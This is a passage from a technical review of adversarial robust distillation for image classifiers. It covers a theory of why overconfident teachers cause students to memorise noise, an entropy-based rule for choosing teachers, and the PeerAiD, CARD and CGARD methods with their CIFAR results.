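f(X) = Σ over filters r and patches p of ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩³

Here ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩ is the inner product, which measures how strongly a filter responds to a patch. Lee and Chung keep every filter perpendicular to v throughout training. The signal patch of an unlearnable input therefore contributes zero to the student's score, which depends only on noise.

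Both teachers are robust and both are confident on learnable inputs. Let q be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct class:

- Confident teacher: q ≈ 1 on unlearnable inputs
- Uncertain teacher: q = 1/2 on unlearnable inputs

The confident teacher is the better classifier of the two, because it uses both features. Lee and Chung call it the "bad" teacher only because it suits this student badly. The student minimises

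q ℓ(y f(X̃)) + (1 − q) ℓ(−y f(X̃)), with ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the cross-entropy between the teacher's soft label and the student's prediction under attack. The teacher receives the clean input, as in ARD and RSLAD. When q = 1, the loss equals that of plain adversarial training.

### The two theorems

The theorems concern the robust test error R, the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the student misclassify a new learnable input:

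R = Pr[ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y f(X + δ) < 0 ]

The first theorem covers plain adversarial training. With high probability, the student learns the shared feature u, meaning that some filter's weight along u reaches at least Ω̃(1/α). (The symbols Õ and Ω̃ mark upper and lower bounds that leave out constants and logarithms.) What happens next depends on the training data:

- No unlearnable inputs: every filter's response to every noise patch stays below Õ(σ₀ σₙ √d), and R ≤ o(1).
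- A few unlearnable inputs: some filter's response to a noise patch of at least one of them grows to Ω̃(1), and R ≥ 1/2 − o(1).

σ₀ is the size of the initial random weights and σₙ is the size of the noise, so the first bound is about how strongly an untrained network responds to noise. The term o(1) shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. With two classes, an error rate of one half is no better than guessing.

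The second theorem covers distillation when the training data contain a few unlearnable inputs. The student again learns u, and then the teacher decides the outcome:

- Uncertain teacher: noise responses stay below Õ(σ₀ σₙ √d), and R ≤ o(1).
- Confident teacher: the student memorises noise from at least one unlearnable input, with a response of at least Ω̃(1), and R ≥ 1/2 − o(1).

The guarantee for the uncertain teacher holds only up to a certain number of training steps. A student of the confident teacher memorises noise well before that limit, so the theorem is more than an argument for stopping early.

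### How the proof works

The proof follows the size of the training push on each input. Differentiating the loss shows that the push towards the correct class is q − s, where s is the student's own probability for that class under attack. The values below illustrate it:

| Input | y f(X̃) | s | Push, confident teacher | Push, uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable, early in training | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
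| Learnable, after learning u | 4 | 0.98 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Unlearnable, no noise memorised | 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Unlearnable, some noise memorised | 1 | 0.73 | +0.27 | −0.23 |

First, the student learns u. Every learnable input contains this feature, so all of them push the same weights in the same direction. A noise patch appears in only one input, so its push is N times weaker, where N is the number of training inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with η as the learning rate, the two processes take

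- T₀ ≈ 1 / (η α³ σ₀) steps to learn u
- T₁ ≈ N / (η σ₀ σₙ³ d^(3/2)) steps to memorise noise

The ratio T₁/T₀ is N (α / (σₙ √d))³. The theorems assume a signal strong enough to make this ratio large, which guarantees that the student learns the signal first.

Second, the push from learnable inputs fades. The student now classifies them correctly with high confidence, so there is little left to correct.

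Third, if the teacher is confident, the push from the unlearnable inputs stays near one half. The student cannot detect v, so it can raise its score on such an input only by responding to the noise in it. Each step strengthens that response, and a stronger response grows faster because the output is cubic. Lee and Chung prove that the confident teacher's gradient on these inputs differs from a hard label's gradient by at most e^(−Ω(d)), so on these inputs the teacher is as harmful as training on hard labels without a teacher.

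Fourth, an attacker exploits what the student has memorised. A new image has its own random noise, which hardly resembles the memorised pattern, so the student still classifies the clean image correctly. But the budget ε is larger than the noise, so the attacker can add the memorised pattern to the image and outweigh the signal. This matches the lost test images, which the final networks classified correctly when clean but not when attacked.

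An uncertain teacher stops this at the third step. Its target of one half on an unlearnable input makes the initial gradient zero, and if the student begins to fit the noise in either direction, the gradient reverses the change.

### What the assumptions leave out

The model assumes that the student fails on some images because its design cannot represent a feature that the teacher uses. However, teachers of the same design as the student can also do harm. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and used two of its checkpoints as teachers for new ResNet-18 students. The checkpoint with the best robust accuracy reduced robust overfitting, and the last checkpoint made it worse. Because the last checkpoint was itself a ResNet-18, it cannot have used a feature that its students were unable to represent. It had probably become confident by memorising its training images,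 and the theorems assume that teachers do not memorise. In the fifteen-teacher retest, an ARD student taught by a ResNet-18 trained with synthetic images was also less robust than a model trained with TRADES.

These cases are consistent with the gradient argument, which requires only a confident target on an image that the student cannot yet classify robustly. They suggest that a capacity gap between teacher and student is only one cause of this mismatch.

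The restriction on the training attack is a more serious problem. During training, the attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along its original direction. For an unlearnable input that direction is v, which the student cannot detect, so the attack has no effect and the student trains on these inputs as an ordinary network would. At test time the attacker may change every patch, including the noise. The theorem therefore proves that the student is vulnerable to a kind of attack that was absent from its training.

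Lee and Chung took the restriction from earlier theory on adversarial training, and argue that failure even in this idealised setting shows that the teacher's supervision is the cause. But the restriction probably makes failure easier, because a full attack during training would penalise the student for relying on noise. Their conclusion may still be right, since real networks overfit even when trained against attacks on every pixel, but the theorem does not explain why those attacks don't prevent overfitting.

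The model has only two classes, and its teachers are either right or evenly split between them, so it cannot represent a teacher that is confident and wrong. The theory therefore does not cover the errors that Zhu and colleagues measured in 2021. It also leaves out partial uncertainty, which a real CIFAR-10 teacher can show, for instance by ruling out eight classes and splitting its probability between the other two.

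R counts only learnable test inputs, because the student has no information about the others and must guess. An uncertain teacher keeps the student from getting worse on learnable images, but doesn't help with the rest, which may be a large group in practice. In the comparison of best and last epochs, 52.13% of test images were misclassified under attack at both epochs with plain adversarial training.

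The proof also needs an extreme setting. The dimension d must exceed roughly N², which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 training images, but a CIFAR image has only 3,072 values. The number of unlearnable inputs can be at most about log d, which is around eight for d = 3,072, whereas ResNet-18 has 5,217. This limit makes the result for the confident teacher more striking, since a handful of unlearnable inputs is enough to ruin the student. But the proof doesn't establish whether an uncertain teacher still protects the student when a tenth of the data is unlearnable.

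Simulations suggest that the theorems' predictions can hold even when d falls far short of the required N². Lee and Chung generated 200 inputs from the model, with d = 100, and trained a student with 80 filters for 4,000 steps. As the share of unlearnable inputs rose, plain adversarial training and the confident teacher both produced perfect robust accuracy on the training inputs, but robust accuracy on the test inputs collapsed. The uncertain teacher's student stayed robust. The simulated student was still unable to detect v by construction, so the simulations test the theorems' numerical conditions but not their main assumption.

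### Tests on CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung then ran a similar experiment on real images. They took CIFAR-10 images from the learnable set and replaced between 0% and 20% of them with unlearnable ones. They trained ResNet-18 students with plain adversarial training, with Gowal's WideResNet-28-10 as a confident teacher, and with Chen's WideResNet-34-10 as an uncertain one. Their earlier work had classed Gowal's teacher as bad and Chen's as good.

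With plain adversarial training and with Gowal's teacher, robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. With Chen's teacher, robust test accuracy was stable even when 20% of the images were unlearnable, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit some of the hard images. The paper reports these results only as curves. Replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones also removes useful training data, but this is unlikely to explain the decline in the other two cases, since Chen's student lost little accuracy.

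A second experiment varied the perturbation budget. A smaller budget leaves fewer unlearnable images, so if those images cause the trouble, the choice of teacher should matter less. The table gives the size of ResNet-18's unlearnable set and the robust test accuracy of students from four teachers, with each teacher's entropy on the unlearnable images in brackets:

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Chen, WRN-34-10 (1.906) | Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 (1.582) | Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 (0.872) | Gowal, WRN-28-10 (0.198) |
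|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 62.12% | 55.05% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

At perturbation budgets of 4/255 and above, the students rank in the order of their teachers' entropy. The difference between the best and worst student is 2.0 points at 2/255 and 13.6 points at 8/255. The theory predicts this, but a smaller budget also makes the whole task easier, which could reduce overfitting for other reasons.

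The third experiment is the comparison of five distillation methods in which early stopping more than halved the gap between two teachers' students. The more robust teacher, Gowal's WideResNet-70-16, has an entropy of only 0.059 on the unlearnable images, about the same as giving 99% of the probability to one class. Chen's WideResNet-34-20 has an entropy of 1.882, equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over six or seven of the ten classes. The generalisation gap in the table is final robust accuracy on the training images minus that on the test images, in points.

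| Method | AutoAttack, low-entropy teacher | AutoAttack, high-entropy teacher | Gap, low-entropy teacher | Gap, high-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% | 53.38 | 22.26 |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% | 53.17 | 29.14 |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% | 57.09 | 28.40 |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% | 53.04 | 30.56 |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% | 49.32 | 30.28 |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% | 53.20 | 28.13 |

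Robust test accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to the last epoch by an average of 7.23 points with the low-entropy teacher and 0.53 points with the high-entropy one. With every method, the less robust teacher produced the more robust student, by 8 to 12 points. Average clean accuracy was also slightly higher with that teacher, at 85.10% against 84.33%.

Memorisation late in training explains only part of this difference, since early stopping narrows the gap but does not close it. Either the low-entropy teacher's students began memorising noise before the peak, or that teacher is worse for some other reason.

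### Choosing a teacher by its entropy on hard images

Lee and Chung use the theory to choose a teacher. Among teachers that are more robust than the student could become without one, they pick the one with the highest entropy on the student's unlearnable images. Finding all of these images would require training 60 networks, so they approximate the set with one. They train a network of the student's design with plain adversarial training, keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy, and collect the training images that it misclassifies under PGD-10. They then give each candidate teacher the attacked versions of those images and calculate its average entropy, H. This takes one training run in total and a quick calculation per teacher, whereas testing the teachers directly would require distilling a student from each.

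For 19 public CIFAR-10 teachers, the correlation between the entropy H and the student's final robust accuracy was above 0.9, whether the reference network came from plain adversarial training or from TRADES. A correlation of 0.9 means that H accounts for about 80% of the variation in the students' robust accuracy. Picking the teacher with the highest clean accuracy or the highest AutoAttack accuracy worked far worse. For AutoAttack accuracy, one figure caption reports a negative correlation and another reports none.

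The published entropies also agree with the fifteen-teacher retest, which includes five of the teachers. The students' figures here are AutoAttack accuracies from that retest:

| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Entropy on unlearnable images | ARD student | AdaAD student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 50.82% | 53.24% |
| Chen, WRN-34-20 | 57.71% | 1.882 | 48.78% | 52.43% |
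| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 47.75% | 52.14% |
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 41.94% | 44.68% |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 40.94% | 43.01% |

The students in both columns follow the order of the entropies exactly, as do those trained with IAD, AKD and IGDM. With RSLAD, only the second and third teachers are swapped.

This is a much better guide than the leaderboard for picking a teacher from the public models. It is weaker evidence that low entropy on hard images causes the failures, because the public teachers also differ in size, training loss and amount of synthetic data, any of which could affect both the teacher's entropy and the student's robustness. The 19 teachers are also not independent cases, since they come from 14 papers and two of them are existing networks that their developers modified after training.

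The rival rules were also easy to beat, since earlier results had shown that a teacher's accuracy is a poor predictor of its student's robustness. A harder test would compare H with the teacher's entropy on all training images, or on the learnable ones. A teacher with high entropy on hard images probably has higher entropy in general, and if its overall entropy predicted the student's robustness equally well, the rule would not need the unlearnable set.

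The rule also doesn't exactly match the theorems, because H is computed on the attacked image, while the student's target in the model, as in ARD and RSLAD, is the teacher's output on the clean image. A teacher that is confident on the clean image but uncertain on the attacked one would score well on H and still give an ARD student the kind of confident target that is harmful according to the theory.

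An experiment on a single teacher could separate these explanations. Researchers could flatten its probabilities on only the unlearnable images, then distil one student from the original teacher and one from the altered version. As a control, they could flatten its probabilities on the same number of learnable images instead. Lee and Chung's experiments vary the images, the budget and the teacher, but they don't vary one teacher's confidence while keeping everything else fixed.

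## Teachers that learn from the student (2024 to 2026)

Lee and Chung's entropy rule picks the best teacher from those that already exist, while PeerAiD, CARD and CGARD fit the guidance to one student. PeerAiD trains a new teacher on attacks on the student. CARD fine-tunes an existing teacher with the student's predictions and then trains the student again. CGARD leaves the teacher's weights alone, but also uses the teacher's output at a second point near each image, where the teacher is at least as sure of the correct class. The three papers report gains of up to 1.7 points under AutoAttack, but none of them tested the overconfident public teachers that did so badly in the fifteen-teacher retest.

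### PeerAiD: a teacher trained on the student's attacks

Zhu and colleagues had found that a robust teacher gets worse at classifying the student's attacks as distillation goes on, and blamed the fact that it never saw them in training. Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *PeerAiD*, remove that cause. They start with two untrained networks, the student and a peer P, and update both at every step on the same student-crafted images:

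- Inner search: find the x̃ that maximises KL(P(x) ‖ S(x̃))
- Peer's loss: γ₁ CE(y, P(x̃)) + γ₂ KL(S(x̃) ‖ P(x̃))
- Student's loss: λ₁ CE(y, S(x̃)) + λ₂ τ² KL(P(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)) + λ₃ τ² KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃))

The search for adversarial examples is the same as in RSLAD, except that the peer replaces the fixed teacher. The last term of the student's loss is the consistency term from TRADES. The peer never trains on attacks built from its own gradients.

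In the cat example, the attack on the student also fools the fixed teacher, so T(x̃) pushes the student only weakly from "dog" to "cat". A peer that had learned to withstand this attack might output (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), which would increase the push from 0.10 to 0.60.

Jung and colleagues compared three kinds of guide on CIFAR-100, all ResNet-18s, and trained a separate student with each:

| Guide | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacks against itself | Accuracy on its student's attacks | Its student's accuracy under attack |
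|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% | 29.69% |
| Pretrained robust teacher | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% | 24.48% |
| Pretrained ordinary network | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% | 14.39% |

The peer has no resistance to attacks on itself, yet it correctly classifies 69% of attacks on the student, 30 percentage points more than the robust teacher. It loses no clean accuracy, probably because it only has to handle the perturbations that the student's gradients produce, not every perturbation within the budget.

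The last row complicates the 2021 diagnosis. The ordinary network correctly classified more of its student's attacks than the robust teacher did of its own student's, but the ordinary network's student was ten points less robust. The two students produced different attacks, so the comparison is rough. Still, accuracy on the student's attacks can't be all that makes a teacher useful.

Jung and colleagues report higher AutoAttack accuracy than every competing method in six main settings. The table gives the best competitor in each, and the peer always has the student's architecture:

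| Network and dataset | Best competitor | Competitor, clean | Competitor, AutoAttack | PeerAiD, clean | PeerAiD, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RSLAD | 81.00% | 51.03% | 85.01% | 52.57% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | RSLAD | 55.45% | 25.96% | 59.35% | 27.33% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | AKD² | 50.47% | 20.01% | 55.19% | 21.67% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | AKD² | 87.83% | 54.25% | 85.64% | 55.21% |
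| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | AKD² | 61.83% | 28.88% | 61.33% | 30.06% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Tiny-ImageNet | AKD² | 54.82% | 24.09% | 58.07% | 24.82% |

On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, PeerAiD trails RSLAD under PGD-20 (29.69% against 30.78%) but leads under AutoAttack, so its gains are not an artifact of testing with PGD. PeerAiD also trains faster than most of its rivals when the time to train their teachers is included. With WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100, it took 30.5 hours on one A100 GPU, compared with 29.5 for AKD², 37.9 for RSLAD and 40.5 for AdaAD.

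Two other differences could explain part of PeerAiD's lead. The competing methods used TRADES teachers with the student's own architecture, and the ResNet-18 teacher on CIFAR-10 scored 49.35%. Jung and colleagues also applied stochastic weight averaging to PeerAiD and AKD² but not to the other methods in this comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing it lowered PeerAiD's score from 21.67% to 20.00%. Adding it to the other methods raised their scores by at most 1.66 points, and all of them stayed below PeerAiD.

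It is also unclear how much the peer teaches the student directly on CIFAR. The appendix of *PeerAiD* gives λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, which would remove the distillation term, so the peer would influence only the search. The commands in the paper's released code swap the two weights, which would remove the hard-label term instead.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) later reran PeerAiD in seven settings for *CARD*, and it trailed RSLAD in all of them, by 0.02 to 2.34 points. RSLAD had better teachers there, at about 54% on CIFAR-10, while PeerAiD cannot use a pretrained teacher. The PeerAiD rerun may also have been weak, since its ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 scored 2.3 and 3.0 points below the figure Jung and colleagues published.

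The peer might also become overconfident. It trains on hard labels, and its accuracy on the attacked training images keeps rising, so by the end it is probably confident about many images that the student cannot classify robustly. Jung and colleagues don't report its entropy. The student barely overfitted on CIFAR-100, losing 0.05 points of AutoAttack accuracy between its best and last checkpoints. But this is weak evidence about the peer, because TRADES lost only 0.04 points in the same test and PeerAiD's loss contains a TRADES term.

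### CARD: refining the teacher with the student's predictions

Li and colleagues posted CARD in October 2026. It wraps around an existing distillation method and has three stages:

1. Train the student with the existing method, such as AdaAD.
2. Freeze the student and fine-tune the teacher for 20 epochs on the student's predictions.
3. Freeze the refined teacher and train the same student for another 30 epochs, with the same loss as in the first stage.

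(CIARD, a 2025 method, instead updates a robust teacher while the student trains, and uses an ordinary teacher alongside it.)

The second stage is the new part. A student that copied its mistakes into a stronger teacher would do damage, so CARD uses two specially chosen inputs for each image:

- Disagreement search: find the x̃ that maximises KL(S(x) ‖ T(x̃))
- Reversed attack: find the x⁻ within the budget that minimises CE(y, S(x⁻))
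- Teacher's loss: KL(S(x) ‖ T(x̃)) + λ KL(S(x⁻) ‖ T(x)), with λ = 0.2

The first term pulls the teacher's prediction on an attacked image towards the student's prediction on the clean one. For the cat, S(x) = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and T(x̃) = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), so the teacher's prediction moves from "dog" towards "cat". The second term trains the teacher on the clean image, using as the target the student's prediction at x⁻, a nearby input that is easier for the student to classify. On CIFAR-10, the student correctly classifies more than 96% of such inputs, compared with 84% of clean ones. However, the search for x⁻ uses the correct label, so the student's feedback is partly a softened version of that label.

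Li and colleagues prove a condition under which the student's feedback leaves the teacher with the right answer. Let q be the student's prediction, p the teacher's prediction after refinement, and m the student's margin, which is its probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other. If

m > 0 and KL(q ‖ p) < m²/2

then the teacher's top class is correct. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which no single probability can differ between q and p by more than √(KL/2). The correct class's lead can therefore shrink by at most twice that amount, which is less than m.

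For the cat, m = 0.30 and the limit is 0.045. Before refinement, KL(S(x) ‖ T(x̃)) is 0.21, so the condition fails, and the teacher answers "dog". "Cat" and "dog" could tie only if the divergence were at least 0.051, so the limit is nearly exact here. The condition gives no protection where the student is wrong, and it requires a very close match where the student is right by only a small margin. Li and colleagues do not report how many training images satisfy it.

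The next table shows AutoAttack accuracy with and without one cycle of CARD. Tiny-ImageNet-10 is a subset with ten classes.

| Student and dataset | Teacher | AdaAD | AdaAD with CARD | IGDM | IGDM with CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 51.90% | 52.26% | 52.75% | 52.92% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 49.57% | 50.36% | 50.20% | 50.69% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 52.02% | 52.22% | 52.65% | 53.10% |
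| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 49.95% | 50.02% | 50.34% | 50.37% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 27.80% | 28.19% | 28.17% | 29.00% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 25.55% | 26.40% | 27.44% | 27.74% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet-10 | WRN-34-10 | 59.40% | 59.40% | 59.80% | 60.80% |

On CIFAR, CARD gained 0.44 points on average over AdaAD and 0.38 over AdaAD with IGDM. The two smallest gains, 0.03 and 0.07, equal three and seven test images. On Tiny-ImageNet-10, CARD improved results with IGDM, did not improve AdaAD, and lowered ARD from 56.40% to 55.40%. That test set has 500 images, so one point is five images, and the gain with IGDM is no more reliable than the loss with ARD. With AdaAD on CIFAR-10, PGD-20 accuracy fell in three of the four settings. A second cycle changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.12 points.

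Some of the gain comes from training longer. When Li and colleagues gave a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100 the extra 30 epochs with the original teacher, its robust accuracy rose from 25.55% to 26.15%. CARD reached 26.40%, so refining the teacher added only 0.25 points. With ResNet-18, refinement added 0.27 points. These differences are within the usual variation between seeds, and Li and colleagues report no repeated runs. Refinement had a clearer effect on clean accuracy, which was about 1.2 points higher in both tests than with extra training alone.

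All of CARD's teachers were trained with squeeze training (ST), a 2023 form of adversarial training that uses low-loss points near each image as well as adversarial ones. Their AutoAttack accuracy is 53.77% and 54.33% on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100, and none of them is among the fifteen teachers in the retest. Li and colleagues don't report the teachers' entropy, but the teachers are probably not overconfident in the harmful sense, because their ResNet-18 students trained with AdaAD score within about two percentage points of them. The worst teachers in the retest had students that scored about 20 points or more below them.

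### CGARD: a second point that favours the teacher

The same group posted CGARD, also in October 2026, in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*. AdaAD evaluates both networks at a single point, the one where they disagree most. CGARD searches for two points within the budget, x̃ for the student and x⁺ for the teacher:

- Inner search: find the x̃ and x⁺ that maximise ½ [KL(S(x̃) ‖ T(x⁺)) + KL(T(x⁺) ‖ S(x̃))], subject to CE(y, T(x⁺)) ≤ CE(y, T(x))
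- Outer loss: 0.3 KL(T(x⁺) ‖ S(x̃)) + 0.7 KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃))

Under the constraint, the teacher must give the correct class at least as much probability at x⁺ as on the clean image. After each of the ten steps, the algorithm checks whether this holds and resets x⁺ to the clean image if it does not.

The teacher's probability for the cat at x⁺ must be at least 0.70. Suppose the search finds a point where T(x⁺) = (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), while T(x̃) is still (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). The two terms of the outer loss are then equivalent to a single term whose target is the weighted average (0.48, 0.44, 0.08), so the student learns "cat". With the clean output T(x) in place of T(x⁺), the average would be (0.42, 0.48, 0.10) and the student would learn "dog". The teacher's output at x⁺ can therefore outweigh its error at x̃, but only if the teacher is very confident at x⁺.

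The paper's argument for x⁺ is based on the teacher's stability. If the teacher's raw scores change by at most L per unit of perturbation, and it assigns probability q to the correct class at some point, then changing its answer takes a perturbation of at least ln(q/(1 − q))/(2L). Raising q from 0.70 to 0.90 makes this minimum 2.6 times as large. The teacher's answer at x⁺ is therefore harder to overturn, but this doesn't show that the student should copy it at x̃, a different point.

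Because CARD and CGARD share a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and report identical scores for AdaAD and RSLAD, their results can go in one table of AutoAttack accuracy:

| Student and dataset | RSLAD | AdaAD | IGDM | CGARD | IGDM with CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.49% | 52.02% | 52.65% | 52.46% | 53.10% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 50.28% | 49.95% | 50.34% | 50.86% | 50.37% |
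| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 28.00% | 27.80% | 28.17% | 28.49% | 29.00% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 26.94% | 25.55% | 27.44% | 27.66% | 27.74% |

CGARD beats the better of AdaAD and RSLAD by 0.44 to 0.72 points in all four settings, but its clean accuracy is 1.2 to 2.0 points lower than AdaAD's in each. The CGARD paper does not compare it with IGDM, which is ahead of CGARD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 to 0.5 points behind in the other settings. CGARD was trained for 300 epochs, while AdaAD's published protocol uses 200, and CARD's ablation shows that 30 extra epochs alone can add half a point.

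In an ablation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, either term of the outer loss alone gave about 51.8% robust accuracy, and using both gave 52.46%. Searching for x⁺ first and then x̃ lowered robust accuracy to 51.01% but raised clean accuracy by 1.29 points.

### Whether surer labels should do harm

CGARD makes part of the student's target more confident. According to the theory in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, this is harmful on images that the student cannot classify robustly. The push towards the correct class is again the target's probability for that class minus the student's own. With CGARD, the target's probability is 0.3 q⁺ + 0.7 q̃, where q⁺ and q̃ are the teacher's probabilities for the correct class at x⁺ and x̃.

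For an overconfident teacher, q⁺ and q̃ are both close to 1. The push on a two-class image that the student finds undecidable is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as with ARD or a hard label. The theory therefore predicts that CGARD would fail with such a teacher much as the other methods do. The second point could hardly worsen the failure, because the teacher's confidence is already close to 1.

An uncertain teacher could be less safe for the student on real images than in theory. In the theoretical model, the training attack cannot change this teacher's answer on hard images, so both q⁺ and q̃ stay at 1/2, the push is zero and the student is safe. On real images, the attack may find a point where the teacher is more confident. If it raises q⁺ to 0.9 and q̃ stays at 0.5, the target becomes 0.62 and the push 0.12, about a quarter of the overconfident teacher's. Because q⁺ has a weight of only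 0.3, the target cannot exceed 0.65 when q̃ is 0.5. The push stops once the student reaches 0.62, so the student would memorise the image only partly. This is a prediction from the mechanism, since the theorems do not cover such targets.

No published experiment tests this directly. In the CGARD ablation, adding the more confident target helped, but the ablation used only one ST teacher and did not report the teacher's entropy or the student's overfitting.

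Lee and Chung ran the closest test. They mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into the outputs of Rebuffi's WideResNet-70-16, a teacher whose students do well, and measured adversarial variance, which is how much students trained on different halves of the data disagree under attack. Variance rose steadily with the share of the correct label, and students with higher variance also overfitted more. This supports the theory's prediction, although Lee and Chung made the labels more confident on every image and used a different method from CGARD's.

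Li and colleagues' tests of other ways to refine the teacher support the same conclusion. With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy was 27.92% after extra training with the original teacher. It was 23.64% with a teacher refined on hard labels, and 26.74% with one refined on its own predictions at points that lower its loss, similar to CGARD's x⁺. Clean accuracy rose by about three points in both cases. Both kinds of refinement probably made the teacher more confident but may also have made it less robust, and the paper doesn't report the refined teachers' own scores.

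In the paper that reported the fifteen-teacher retest, Lee and Chung also proposed a distillation method of their own, SAAD, which does nearly the opposite of CGARD. It weights each training image by the teacher's entropy on the attacked version, so images on which the teacher is confident get little weight. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD brought a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 to 50.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.94% for IGDM, the method it builds on. With a teacher that already worked well, Chen's WideResNet-34-20, the results were almost equal, at 52.69% for SAAD and 52.55% for IGDM.
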